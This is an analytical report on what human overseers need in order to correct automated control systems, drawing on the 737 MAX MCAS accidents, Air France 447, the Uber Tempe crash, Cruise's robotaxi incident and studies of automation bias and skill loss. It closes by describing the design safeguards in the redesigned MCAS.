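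The families appealed, and on 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. In May it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Boeing has admitted the facts of the offence but has not been convicted of it, and the government can revive the charge if the company breaks the new agreement.

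### Knowing what the automation is doing

Mode awareness means knowing which mode an automatic system is in, why it is in that mode and what it will do next. A driver has lost mode awareness if she takes her foot off the accelerator because she thinks cruise control is on when it has dropped to standby. Airliners usually show the autopilot's mode as a short caption on the main flight display. MCAS had no caption or light, so pilots could recognise it only by its effects. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing told investigators that these effects were easy to notice. The trim wheels beside the pilots would turn, the flight path would change and the column would become heavier.

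Pilots could notice these effects and still misread them. An older 737 function called speed trim also turns the trim wheels during ordinary hand flying, so a moving wheel does not necessarily mean something is wrong. According to the Indonesian investigators, the crew of Lion Air 043 told their airline in a separate electronic report after landing in Jakarta that speed trim had been running in the wrong direction. The pilots had noticed the movement and attributed it to the automatic trim function they knew about.

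The 737 MAX was supposed to have one message that directly indicated a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The words AOA DISAGREE should have appeared when the two sensors' readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. On both Lion Air flights, they differed by about 21 degrees. Boeing intended the message to be standard, but the display software activated it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge, so it did not work on most aircraft.

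Boeing disclosed in May 2019 that its engineers had found the error in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. They judged that it did not affect safety and left the fix for a later software update. The company did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

It is hard to know whether the message would have changed what the pilots did, because it was about the sensor, not the stabilizer. It would more clearly have helped the engineers on the ground. The Indonesian investigators counted the missing message as a contributing factor because the crew of flight 043 never saw the alert and so could not log it, and a log entry would have pointed the engineers to the new sensor.

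### One bad sensor, several alerts

The air-data unit on a 737 uses the angle-of-attack reading to correct the measured airspeed and altitude, and the same reading feeds the stall warning. A false reading on the left side therefore set off the stick shaker and made the captain's speed and altitude differ from the first officer's, which triggered an alert for each difference. The NTSB found this combination on both accident flights and on Lion Air 043. The crew of Ethiopian 302 also received a master caution, a general signal to look for a more specific alert.

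The speed and altitude alerts were accurate, but neither showed the pilots that a sensor had failed or that MCAS was using it. Each alert also led to its own checklist. The crew of Lion Air 043 worked through checklists for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer, and only the stabilizer checklist dealt with what was pushing the nose down.

The NTSB explained that in a highly integrated aircraft, each connected system registers a failure and may raise its own alert. Research it reviewed suggests that competing alerts can use up and narrow a pilot's attention, so that the pilot responds late or in the wrong order. An FAA team had warned in 1996 that secondary warnings could make the primary failure hard to find. The NTSB recommended that the FAA write standards for diagnostic tools that show crews the most urgent action, and then require these tools on airliners.

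The loss of Air France 447 suggests that operators need more than a central list of faults. The flight, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wing stalled. The A330's central screen showed a series of failure messages, with actions for the crew. French investigators concluded that these successive messages did not help the crew diagnose the blocked probes quickly or connect the messages with the right procedure. They recommended that the European regulator study a dedicated warning for such cases.

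The stall warning made matters worse. The computers rejected angle-of-attack data when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the speed reading recovered and the warning started again.

The A330's automation had handed control to the pilots, whereas MCAS kept moving the tail. But both crews saw the effects of a sensor fault and had to work out the cause while flying the aircraft. A display that ranked those effects by urgency would still leave the crew to find the cause. It would help more to show that the speed readings were unreliable, or that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed and automatic trim was using one of them.

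### Would more information have helped?

Boeing's argument for leaving MCAS out of the manual was partly sound. Mike Sinnett, a Boeing vice-president, told American Airlines pilots in November 2018 that the company tried not to overload crews with unnecessary information. He doubted that knowing about MCAS would have changed the outcome. Pilots cannot learn every function in an aircraft's software, and most would never have encountered MCAS. If it failed, the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer was supposed to work whatever the cause. The crew of Lion Air 043 stopped the stabilizer's movement without knowing that MCAS existed.

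The claim that pilots would rarely meet MCAS became much weaker once Boeing extended the function to ordinary flying speeds. The claim about the procedure depended on pilots recognising when to use it, and Boeing had concluded that they would recognise "continuous" nose-down movement as a runaway. But MCAS moved the tail in bursts, pausing after each correction by the pilots. A pilot watching for continuous movement might well think he had already solved the problem. One or two sentences in the manual about this pattern would have corrected that impression.

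Overload from a manual is also different from overload in an emergency, because pilots read manuals on the ground, and what they learn there can reduce how much they have to work out in the air. The Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that a function that needs no pilot involvement while it works may still need intervention when it fails. If the manuals omit such a function, pilots are unlikely to know about it and may not recognise its failure.

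That suggests that a function belongs in the user's documents if its failure requires the user to act. MCAS meets this criterion. Boeing's safety case relied on pilots to respond if MCAS failed, so Boeing could not reasonably treat it as something they did not need to know about. Most of an airliner's software would not meet the criterion, so the rule need not make manuals much longer.

The order and emphasis of information matter too. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued a directive describing the repeated nose-down trim and telling pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian 302 crew used the switches, which the Lion Air 610 crew never did. This difference is consistent with the directive having helped pilots recognise the failure, though two flights are weak evidence. However, the step that the Ethiopian crew missed, trimming electrically before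 using the switches, appeared in a note as something pilots could do. Panel members later recommended that the procedure adequately emphasise this step.

Simulator experiments offer some support for better displays. In *Peripheral Visual Feedback*, Mark Nikolic and Nadine Sarter (2001) compared the usual cockpit indications with two displays in pilots' peripheral vision. Both peripheral displays helped pilots detect uncommanded changes in an automated system faster and more often, without interfering more with their other visual tasks. Designers can therefore sometimes give operators more information without distracting them, if they place it where it doesn't compete with other tasks.

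Telling pilots what to do carries a larger risk than showing them what is wrong. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches with ice forming on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a display showing where the ice was, and nine had a display telling them how to respond. Both aids improved performance when accurate, but when the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if the display gave instructions. A tool that ranks alerts would face the same problem, because it would depend on sensors that can fail. It should therefore show the evidence for its diagnosis along with the recommended action.

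Neither experiment tested whether ranking helps when one fault sets off several alerts. The NTSB's proposal for diagnostic tools is a reasonable inference from accidents and workload research, but designers would still need to test such a tool on crews who do not know which sensor has failed.

### Records after an event

A data recorder built for investigators is a poor substitute for a short, accurate report to the next people who will use the machine. When engineers cleared the Lion Air aircraft for its last flight, its flight data recorder already held the repeated nose-down commands and the gap between the two sensors' readings, but nothing in the log led them to check it. The captain of the previous flight had also left out his use of the cutout switches, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

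After an accident, recordings let investigators compare what users did with the assumptions in the safety assessment. The NTSB based its criticism of Boeing's assumptions on such a comparison. Investigators of the Air France 447 accident waited almost two years for such recordings, until searchers recovered the recorders from the seabed. Before that, they relied largely on 24 maintenance messages that the aircraft had sent automatically in its last minutes.

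Regulators also depend on what the company chooses to tell them. After the Lion Air crash, a Boeing employee falsely told the FAA's training staff that he had not known about the wider use of MCAS, according to the statement of facts in Boeing's agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. He also caused Boeing to give a presentation saying that the company and the FAA had agreed to remove MCAS from the training report, without mentioning that the FAA had agreed based on out-of-date information.

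In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise's early statements to the press described the collision and the stop but left out the dragging.

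The next day Cruise staff met regulators and tried to show them the video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that internet problems had probably prevented some officials from seeing all of it. The staff had planned to rely on the video to show what happened, and did not mention the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the collision. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

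The first part of the video showed a collision that a human driver had started, but the missing seconds showed a fault in Cruise's own software, which changed what regulators had to decide. Cruise corrected the fault by recalling all 950 of its cars.

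## What a human overseer needs in order to intervene

A person who knows how an automated control system works may still be unable to correct it. The crew of Ethiopian 302 found the right switches in under a minute, used them, and still lost the aircraft. To intervene successfully, an overseer has to:

1. notice that something is wrong;
2. understand what the system is doing, at least well enough to choose a response;
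3. know a remedy that works in the present situation;
4. have the power to apply it, which includes enough physical strength and, in a workplace, permission to stop the machine;
5. have time to do all of this before the harm occurs.

Nobody on Lion Air 610 identified the cutout switches as the remedy. The Ethiopian crew did, but they used the switches while the aircraft was out of trim and could then no longer trim it electrically.

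### Time and risk

An inequality expresses the time condition:

*detection time + diagnosis time + action time < time available*

Action time includes the machine's response to the person's command. Suppose a partly automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead, which the automation has not recognised. The car will reach the lorry in five seconds, but it needs about 64 metres to stop, even with hard braking. The driver therefore has 86 metres, or just under three seconds, to see the lorry, realise that the car is not going to brake, and press the pedal.

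A second formula connects the overseer to the safety target:

*rate of loss = rate of the triggering failure × probability that the person fails to correct it*

Suppose a sensor fault triggers a dangerous movement once in 100,000 flight hours, and the target is at most one loss in a billion hours. To meet that target, the crew can fail to correct the movement only once in 10,000 events. If they fail once in 100, the fault destroys an aircraft every 10 million hours on average, which is 100 times the target rate.

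One failure in 100 would be a good performance. If each of the five conditions holds 99 per cent of the time, given that the earlier ones hold, the person fails in about one event in 20, and the system misses its target by a factor of nearly 500.

Adding a second pilot helps less than it would if the two pilots' failures were independent. If each failed independently once in 100 events, both would fail only once in 10,000, which meets the target. But two pilots in one cockpit see the same misleading alerts, have learned from the same manual and run out of time at the same moment, so whatever causes one to fail may well cause the other to fail too.

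The formula treats every uncorrected failure as a loss, which is too pessimistic for many systems. It also leaves out accidents that people cause by intervening when the system is working properly.

### Boeing's four assumptions

FAA guidance did not require Boeing to quantify the likelihood of pilot failure. Boeing relied on assumptions about how pilots would respond, and the NTSB lists four of them. The table shows each assumption, the conditions it depended on, and what happened on the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines flights.

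| Boeing's assumption | Conditions taken for granted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Crews readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure | Notice, power | The crew of Lion Air 043 went through several MCAS activations before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself |
| Countering the failure takes no exceptional skill or strength | Power | Pilots on both accident flights pulled with more than 90 pounds of force |
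| The pilot acts immediately to relieve the control forces, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions | Remedy, time | The Ethiopian captain's first trim input reversed only a small part of the MCAS movement |
| Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised | Understanding, remedy | The crew of Lion Air 610 never used the cutout switches |

These assumptions supported the "major" classification. If all four hold, an unwanted MCAS movement only means some extra work for the pilots and a heavy column for a few seconds. Boeing also concluded that pilots could return the aircraft to level flight with the column alone or with the trim. That may be true after one movement from a trimmed position, but the crews could not hold the nose up for long with the column after several.

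The third assumption came almost word for word from the FAA's flight test guide. Under the guide, manufacturers were to assume that pilots would relieve high control forces immediately, so the forces would not last for any significant time. This makes sense for a pilot who has just lowered the flaps and needs to re-trim. But in a failure analysis, it rules out the situation on Ethiopian 302, where the crew pulled on the controls for two and a half minutes.

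Boeing was following accepted practice, which had a known weakness. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry reported that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, and that the qualitative methods were unsatisfactory. In 2019, the NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by then but that certification still did not require them. It asked the FAA to develop tools for checking assumptions about pilots and then to re-examine the assumptions its own guidance allowed.

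### How long pilots take

For some autopilot failures, the FAA's test guidance accepts a three-second delay between the pilot recognising the failure and acting on it. During an approach, when crews should be watching closely, it accepts one second. Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, quote a 1983 article saying that no available studies supported these figures, and report a suggestion that they came from tests of airline pilots at a US Air Force base in the 1960s. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, says more broadly that pilot training and the design of cockpit electronics and flight procedures rest on estimates or rules of thumb about how pilots perform.

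Beringer and Harris, of the FAA's medical research institute, measured the delays in a simulator set up as a Piper Malibu, a small single-engine aircraft. They told private and professional pilots that the study was about using autopilots in routine flying. Each pilot flew for over an hour, mostly on autopilot, and faced four malfunctions about 15 minutes apart. The table gives median times from the second of their two studies, which had 24 participants.

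| Malfunction | First response | Later step |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot rolls the aircraft at full rate | 3.1 seconds | 3.1 seconds to disconnect the autopilot |
| Aircraft slowly pitches down | 12.5 seconds | 15.4 seconds to disconnect the autopilot |
| Attitude indicator drifts and the autopilot follows it | 34.8 seconds to suspect a fault | 39.6 seconds to identify the failed instrument |
| Trim runs away nose-down | 6.1 seconds | 16.1 seconds to pull the circuit breaker |

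Pilots responded to the sudden roll about as quickly as the guidance assumed. The roll was obvious to anyone in the cockpit, and one button corrected it. The nose-down trim runaway was much harder to handle. At first the autopilot held the nose up against the trim, which hid the fault. Pressing the disconnect button only partly solved the problem, because the trim motor kept running unless the pilot held the button down or pulled a circuit breaker.

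Thirteen of the 24 pilots failed to recover from the trim runaway. The researchers froze the simulator when the aircraft exceeded its speed limit or was still descending fast within 100 feet of the ground. In one typical case, the fault began during a climb, and less than seven seconds later the nose was 18 degrees below the horizon. Half the pilots heard a warning tone, but it made no visible difference. Seven of the pilots who failed had the tone and six did not. In the earlier study, two of the 29 pilots did not hear the tone, possibly because of hearing loss.

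If pilots failed that often after a trigger that occurred once in 100,000 hours, the rate of loss would be about 5,400 times the one-in-a-billion target. The result does not transfer directly to airliners, because many of these pilots flew for pleasure, all of them flew alone, and the researchers had deliberately removed a feature that switches the real autopilot off when the trim runs away. But as with MCAS, the main difficulty was that the obvious first action did not stop the trim permanently.

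Data on airline crews are scarce. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), a literature review for the FAA, found that Beringer and Harris's work was one of the few studies to have measured response times. Airline pilots have more training and a colleague beside them, but they also fly more complicated aircraft. They may also react more slowly than the test pilots who evaluate the designs. Werfelman (2023) reports a small study in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to unreliable airspeed readings.

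Memorised procedures can save time, but only if pilots remember them. Chandra and colleagues describe an experiment in which Au seated 16 Boeing 737 airline pilots in front of a poster of the cockpit and described the signs of five failures, including a runaway stabilizer. The pilots had trouble identifying the failures and choosing the right procedure. They also left out steps, added steps or did them in the wrong order, even though nothing was at stake and nobody had to fly. Au had told them the study was about designing alerts, so they had not revised the procedures beforehand.

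Lack of practice is one likely reason. US military pilots in the 1970s reviewed their memorised steps at least three times a month and took a test every month. Au found that airline pilots studied theirs only before a proficiency check, usually every six or 12 months. The lists can also be long. One airline's runaway-stabilizer checklist for the previous generation of the 737 had ten steps to memorise, while FAA guidance now recommends at most three. A manufacturer that counts a memorised procedure as a safeguard therefore also relies on how each airline trains its pilots.

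### Watching a machine that usually works

Overseers need practice to intervene well, but most overseers of automated control systems spend nearly all their time watching. Bainbridge (1983) argues in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Those remaining tasks are often the hardest ones, and the automation has taken away the easy work that kept the operator in practice.

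Bainbridge's argument covers several of the five conditions. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, so they will miss rare faults. An operator who has not been controlling the process also does not understand its current state. Bainbridge noted that workers in manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from automation in an emergency has no time to do this. The operator's skills have also faded, and an unusual fault calls for more skill than normal.

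Bainbridge also described a limit that training cannot remove. If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and more accurately than people do, a person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she concluded that the response must be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

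A US transport department audit, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, cites an FAA estimate that airline crews use automation for 90 per cent of flight time, and reports experts' doubts about whether pilots get enough practice at flying by hand. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact. They had more trouble with the mental work that the automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. Regular hand flying may therefore not be enough practice for the diagnosis that an intervention requires.

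Studies of automated driving show that people take longer to regain control when they have not been watching the road. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest took more than 25 seconds. In the example of the stationary lorry, the driver had less than three seconds to take over.

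People take over faster when they have to, so unhurried takeovers probably overstate the delay in an emergency. But hurried drivers also intervene less well. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided faster, but their driving was generally worse, with fewer mirror checks and more braking. Measuring only the time until the driver's hands touch the wheel therefore misses how well the driver intervenes.

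Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Students without an automated aid caught 97 per cent of certain events, while those with a usually reliable aid caught only 59 per cent of the same events when the aid failed to point them out.

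Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast scans with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose correctly only 20 per cent of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

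Skill loss can set in quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find bowel growths. Working without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of examinations before its introduction and 22 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the fall. Neither medical study involved moving machinery, and doctors have more time than pilots, but both studies suggest that qualified professionals are vulnerable to the effects Bainbridge described.

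*The ironies of human factors* (2025) challenges this tradition, arguing that specialists too often treat human variability as a fault to control, even though procedures and other safety measures depend on people's ability to adapt. Airline experience supports this. Chandra and colleagues cite a finding that malfunctions posed a threat on about a fifth of normal flights, and crews nearly always cope with them. In their own review of accident reports, they found that experienced crews made sound and timely decisions, including the crew that landed an Airbus on the Hudson River in 2009 after losing thrust in both engines.

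Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, add that advanced aircraft can now get into too many states for checklists to cover. Someone has to deal with the cases that the designers did not foresee. Bainbridge also expected people to remain necessary. The evidence suggests that people do poorly when they must wait a long time for a rare fault and then correct it within seconds. There is much less evidence against relying on people who have time to think and are already involved in the task.

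### The crash in Tempe

Uber gave its test drivers the job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its automated cars, a modified Volvo, was driving itself around a test route in Tempe, Arizona. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h) and killed her. The employee behind the wheel was supposed to be watching the road, but her phone was streaming a television show.

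The automated system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist in turn, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent and that braking within its limits could no longer prevent it. Uber had designed the system to rely on the operator in that situation rather than brake hard to make the crash less severe.

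The operator had a clear view of Herzberg for all 5.6 seconds. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up with about one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck. The investigators found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The operator had completed three weeks of training, had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, and had working brakes and a steering wheel. Four of the five conditions were in place or within reach, but oversight failed because she did not notice Herzberg in time.

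Uber had made that failure more likely. Less than five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB found that this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. Nobody else was there to watch the road or object to the phone, which had been streaming the show for about 40 minutes by the time of the crash. Uber banned phones and had a camera pointing at the driver, but it rarely reviewed the recordings and could not document how often it had done so.

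Uber also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its emergency braking on and no response from the driver. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the car might have avoided her less often in reality.

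The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber's failures could reasonably be called the probable cause and the operator's lapse a contributing factor, because an employer that asks someone to watch a machine that usually works, alone and at night, should expect attention to lapse and plan for it. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's safety systems available during automated driving.

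### Control, responsibility and blame

The five conditions concern a person who steps in during an emergency. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask more broadly when a machine's behaviour remains under human control, and they propose two requirements. Tracking means the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Tracing means at least one person in the chain of design and use both understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

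MCAS failed both tests. The reason to push the nose down was a nearby stall, but MCAS pushed it down whenever one sensor gave a high reading, whether or not a stall was near. It failed the tracing test because the pilots did not know that the function existed, and knowledge of it was scattered among groups at Boeing and the FAA. On this account, putting a person at the controls is not enough, because a pilot who can move a switch but does not know what the machine is doing influences the outcome without meaningfully controlling it.

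Under this account, a system can be under meaningful human control with nobody supervising it from moment to moment. An airbag deploys faster than any driver could decide, yet its designers can build it to respond to the right facts and can answer for the result. The requirements are hard to test because people involved with one system often have conflicting reasons, and the tracking requirement does not by itself settle whose should prevail. A passenger may want to arrive quickly while a pedestrian wants the car to slow down. Engineers can measure response times and control forces much more easily, so the two approaches work best together. The philosophical account provides a basis for deciding who should have control, and the five conditions provide a way to check whether they do.

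In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or recommend such oversight. He found that they rested on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms, though the research mostly indicates that they cannot. He also argued that by promising a human check, the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff.

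His argument was about decisions such as who gets bail or benefits, but it also fits the 737 MAX well. A design that depended on one sensor was accepted partly because of an unsupported belief that pilots would respond correctly.

One reply is that the alternatives to human oversight may be worse. An agency can choose not to use an algorithm to set bail, but an airliner with a failed computer still has to land, and for many failures a pilot remains the best available safeguard. A second reply is that the fault lies in accepting oversight without evidence. This is consistent with Green's own proposal that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews the decision. Aviation regulators already ask for something similar when a manufacturer relies on pilots' actions to show that an aircraft is safe, though much of that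 evidence can be expert judgement.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, even if that person had little control over it. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, but here the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France 447, where much of the public discussion centred on the operators' mistakes.

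The aftermath of the Tempe crash resembles her description. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The operator was watching a television show in a moving car, against a rule she knew, and a glance at the road would probably have saved Herzberg's life. She also had far more control than the pilots of Lion Air 610 did. It is fair to blame her in part, but the objection is that only she was prosecuted, although investigators had found serious failings at Uber.

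Blame does not always fall on the operator. After the 737 MAX crashes, some early commentary criticised the pilots, but the official investigations focused on the aircraft's design and prosecutors charged Boeing. Long investigations with good flight data made that possible. Elish's warning applies most strongly where records are poor or where the manufacturer controls them. It also implies that if the designers of any new arrangement expect to hold a person responsible for failures, they should be able to show that the person could have prevented them.

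### The 2026 navigation fault

A recent FAA decision also relied on pilots to handle a software fault. In August 2026 Boeing warned airlines about the fault, which affects two versions of the 737's flight management computer software. The computer can guide the autopilot along a planned vertical path. If pilots change the planned route after a missed approach, in which they abandon a landing and climb away, the autopilot can drop this guidance and switch to a simpler way of controlling pitch. The fault delayed certification of the 737 MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft.

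On 2 October an FAA review board decided that the fault was not a safety concern (Johnsson, 2026, *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn't a safety hazard*). The agency's reasons were that pilots keep full control of the aircraft and that the indications to them are "clear and unambiguous". It planned to send airlines and foreign regulators a bulletin that points to Boeing's guidance on recognising and handling the problem.

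The FAA's reasons cover whether pilots will notice the fault and whether they have the power to deal with it. The bulletins should help them understand it and know what to do. Pilots also need enough time to respond. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* that the fault increases pilots' workload during a critical phase of flight. After a missed approach, the aircraft is low, and the crew may be retracting the flaps and landing gear, talking to controllers and setting up a new route, so they could miss a mode change that would be obvious in cruise.

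Even so, the decision looks reasonable on these facts. MCAS kept moving the tail against the pilots, whereas this fault removes some assistance but leaves them with normal controls. If they are slow to notice, the aircraft may leave its planned path, but they do not have to fight the controls to recover. Boeing also told airlines about the fault before the FAA made its decision. The claim that the indications are clear is the least certain part, because it depends on what busy crews notice. A simulator trial could test this directly by having airline pilots fly missed approaches without knowing that the mode was about to change. Until airlines install the permanent software change that Boeing is developing, their crews will have to catch the fault themselves.

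## Safeguards that do not depend on the human overseer

In the earlier example, the crew fails to correct one dangerous fault in 100. Training that halved those failures would still leave the rate of loss at 50 times the target. If engineers make the fault harmless, the crew does not have to respond to it. This is the main argument for relying on human action only for the hazards that remain after engineers have removed or limited what they can.

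### Design before warnings and training

The findings of the Joint Authorities Technical Review also put design ahead of warnings, training and procedures. Its chair wrote in the covering letter that certification should ensure that aircraft follow fail-safe principles, which deal with hazards through design, "minimizing reliance on pilot action as primary means of risk mitigation".

Boeing's own instructions for safe design required much the same. The panel found that Boeing had not followed them for MCAS and had instead relied on pilots before considering whether to eliminate the hazards or add design features or warnings. The panel also had the impression that Boeing used functional hazard assessments to record a design it had already chosen rather than to find hazards and change the design. Panel members recommended that the FAA re-examine every "major" hazard controlled mainly by crew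 action to see whether it could be catastrophic.

Design also protects against failures that nobody predicted. A limit on how far the tail can move works whatever caused the movement and whoever is flying, but a procedure helps only with the kinds of failure it was written for. Panel members wanted manufacturers to build in as much fault tolerance as practicable, partly to cover unforeseen situations and unconfirmed assumptions.

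### The main tools

The table applies five common safeguards to a car's automatic emergency brake.

| Safeguard | Example in an emergency brake | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing sensors | The car brakes only if a radar and a camera both detect an obstacle | Both may misread the same scene |
| Limiting authority | The system can brake hard only once, and only briefly | The limit also weakens the response to a real obstacle |
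| Shutting down on disagreement | If the radar and camera disagree for long enough, the system switches itself off and warns the driver | The driver loses the protection |
| Independent monitor | A second computer repeats the calculation and can block the first one's command | The same software error may affect both computers |
| Safe state | After a fault, the system releases the brakes and leaves the driver in control | Some machines have no condition that is always safe |

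When two sensors disagree, the computer cannot determine which is wrong, so it usually shuts the function down. With three, it can reject the reading that differs from the other two and keep the function running. The choice between two and three sensors depends on whether the machine is safe without the function. Under the FAA's rules, a function that an aircraft needs for continued safe flight and landing must still work after a single failure. If the aircraft can fly and land safely without it, the function may switch itself off.

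### The redesigned MCAS

Boeing chose to let MCAS switch itself off. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required airlines to install the new software before the grounded aircraft could carry passengers again. FAA (2022), a summary of the agency's review, explains how it works:

1. Once the flaps are up, the flight control computers compare the two angle-of-attack sensors. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computers disable MCAS and the speed trim function for the rest of the flight and turn on a warning light.
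2. If the readings are closer than that, the computer takes the middle one of three numbers: the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. This reduces the effect of a sensor whose reading swings up and down.
3. MCAS activates only if the angle of attack rises from below the threshold to above it while the flaps are up and the pilots are flying by hand.
4. It can then move the stabilizer nose-down by at most 2.5 degrees in total. The pilots' trim switches interrupt the movement, and afterwards MCAS can use only what is left of that one command. It cannot start another until the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold and risen again.
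5. If the stabilizer still ends up too far from where it was when MCAS first activated, the computer disables MCAS. Boeing set this limit so that pilots can hold the aircraft level with the control column alone.
6. Each flight control computer also checks the other's trim commands against its own calculation. If they differ for a total of one second, it blocks the other computer's commands.

On both accident flights the sensors differed by far more than 5.5 degrees, so the first step would have disabled MCAS soon after the flaps came up. The third step adds protection because a sensor that has read high since take-off is already above the threshold and so never crosses it from below.

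A single command can still move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. At 0.27 degrees per second, a full command takes about nine seconds, as it did on the accident flights. But commands can no longer add up while a reading stays high, so pilots do not have to keep cancelling them.

Boeing based the 5.5-degree threshold on the sensors' tolerances and on normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. A lower threshold would disable MCAS unnecessarily, and a higher one would let more bad data through. The FAA tested the aircraft with sensor readings that differed by up to 5.5 degrees and MCAS still available, and found it safe.

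Families of the Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 victims and the British Airline Pilots Association (BALPA) wanted at least three sources of angle-of-attack data, so that MCAS could keep working when one failed. The FAA replied that the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS. In normal flight, the aircraft should never reach an angle of attack high enough to activate MCAS. If the aircraft does reach that angle with MCAS off, the column feels lighter than the rules require, but the pilot can still push the nose down. This is a good case for letting MCAS shut down when a sensor fails. A third sensor would make MCAS available more often, but the aircraft does not need one to fly safely.

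The new design still allows MCAS to run on one sensor if the aircraft detects an electrical fault in the other sensor's circuit and discards its data. The pilots learn of this only when they check for stored warnings during the descent. BALPA and the Turkish regulator objected. The FAA answered that an undetected failure of the second sensor on the same flight would be extremely improbable and would cause only one activation, which pilots can control with the column or the trim switches.

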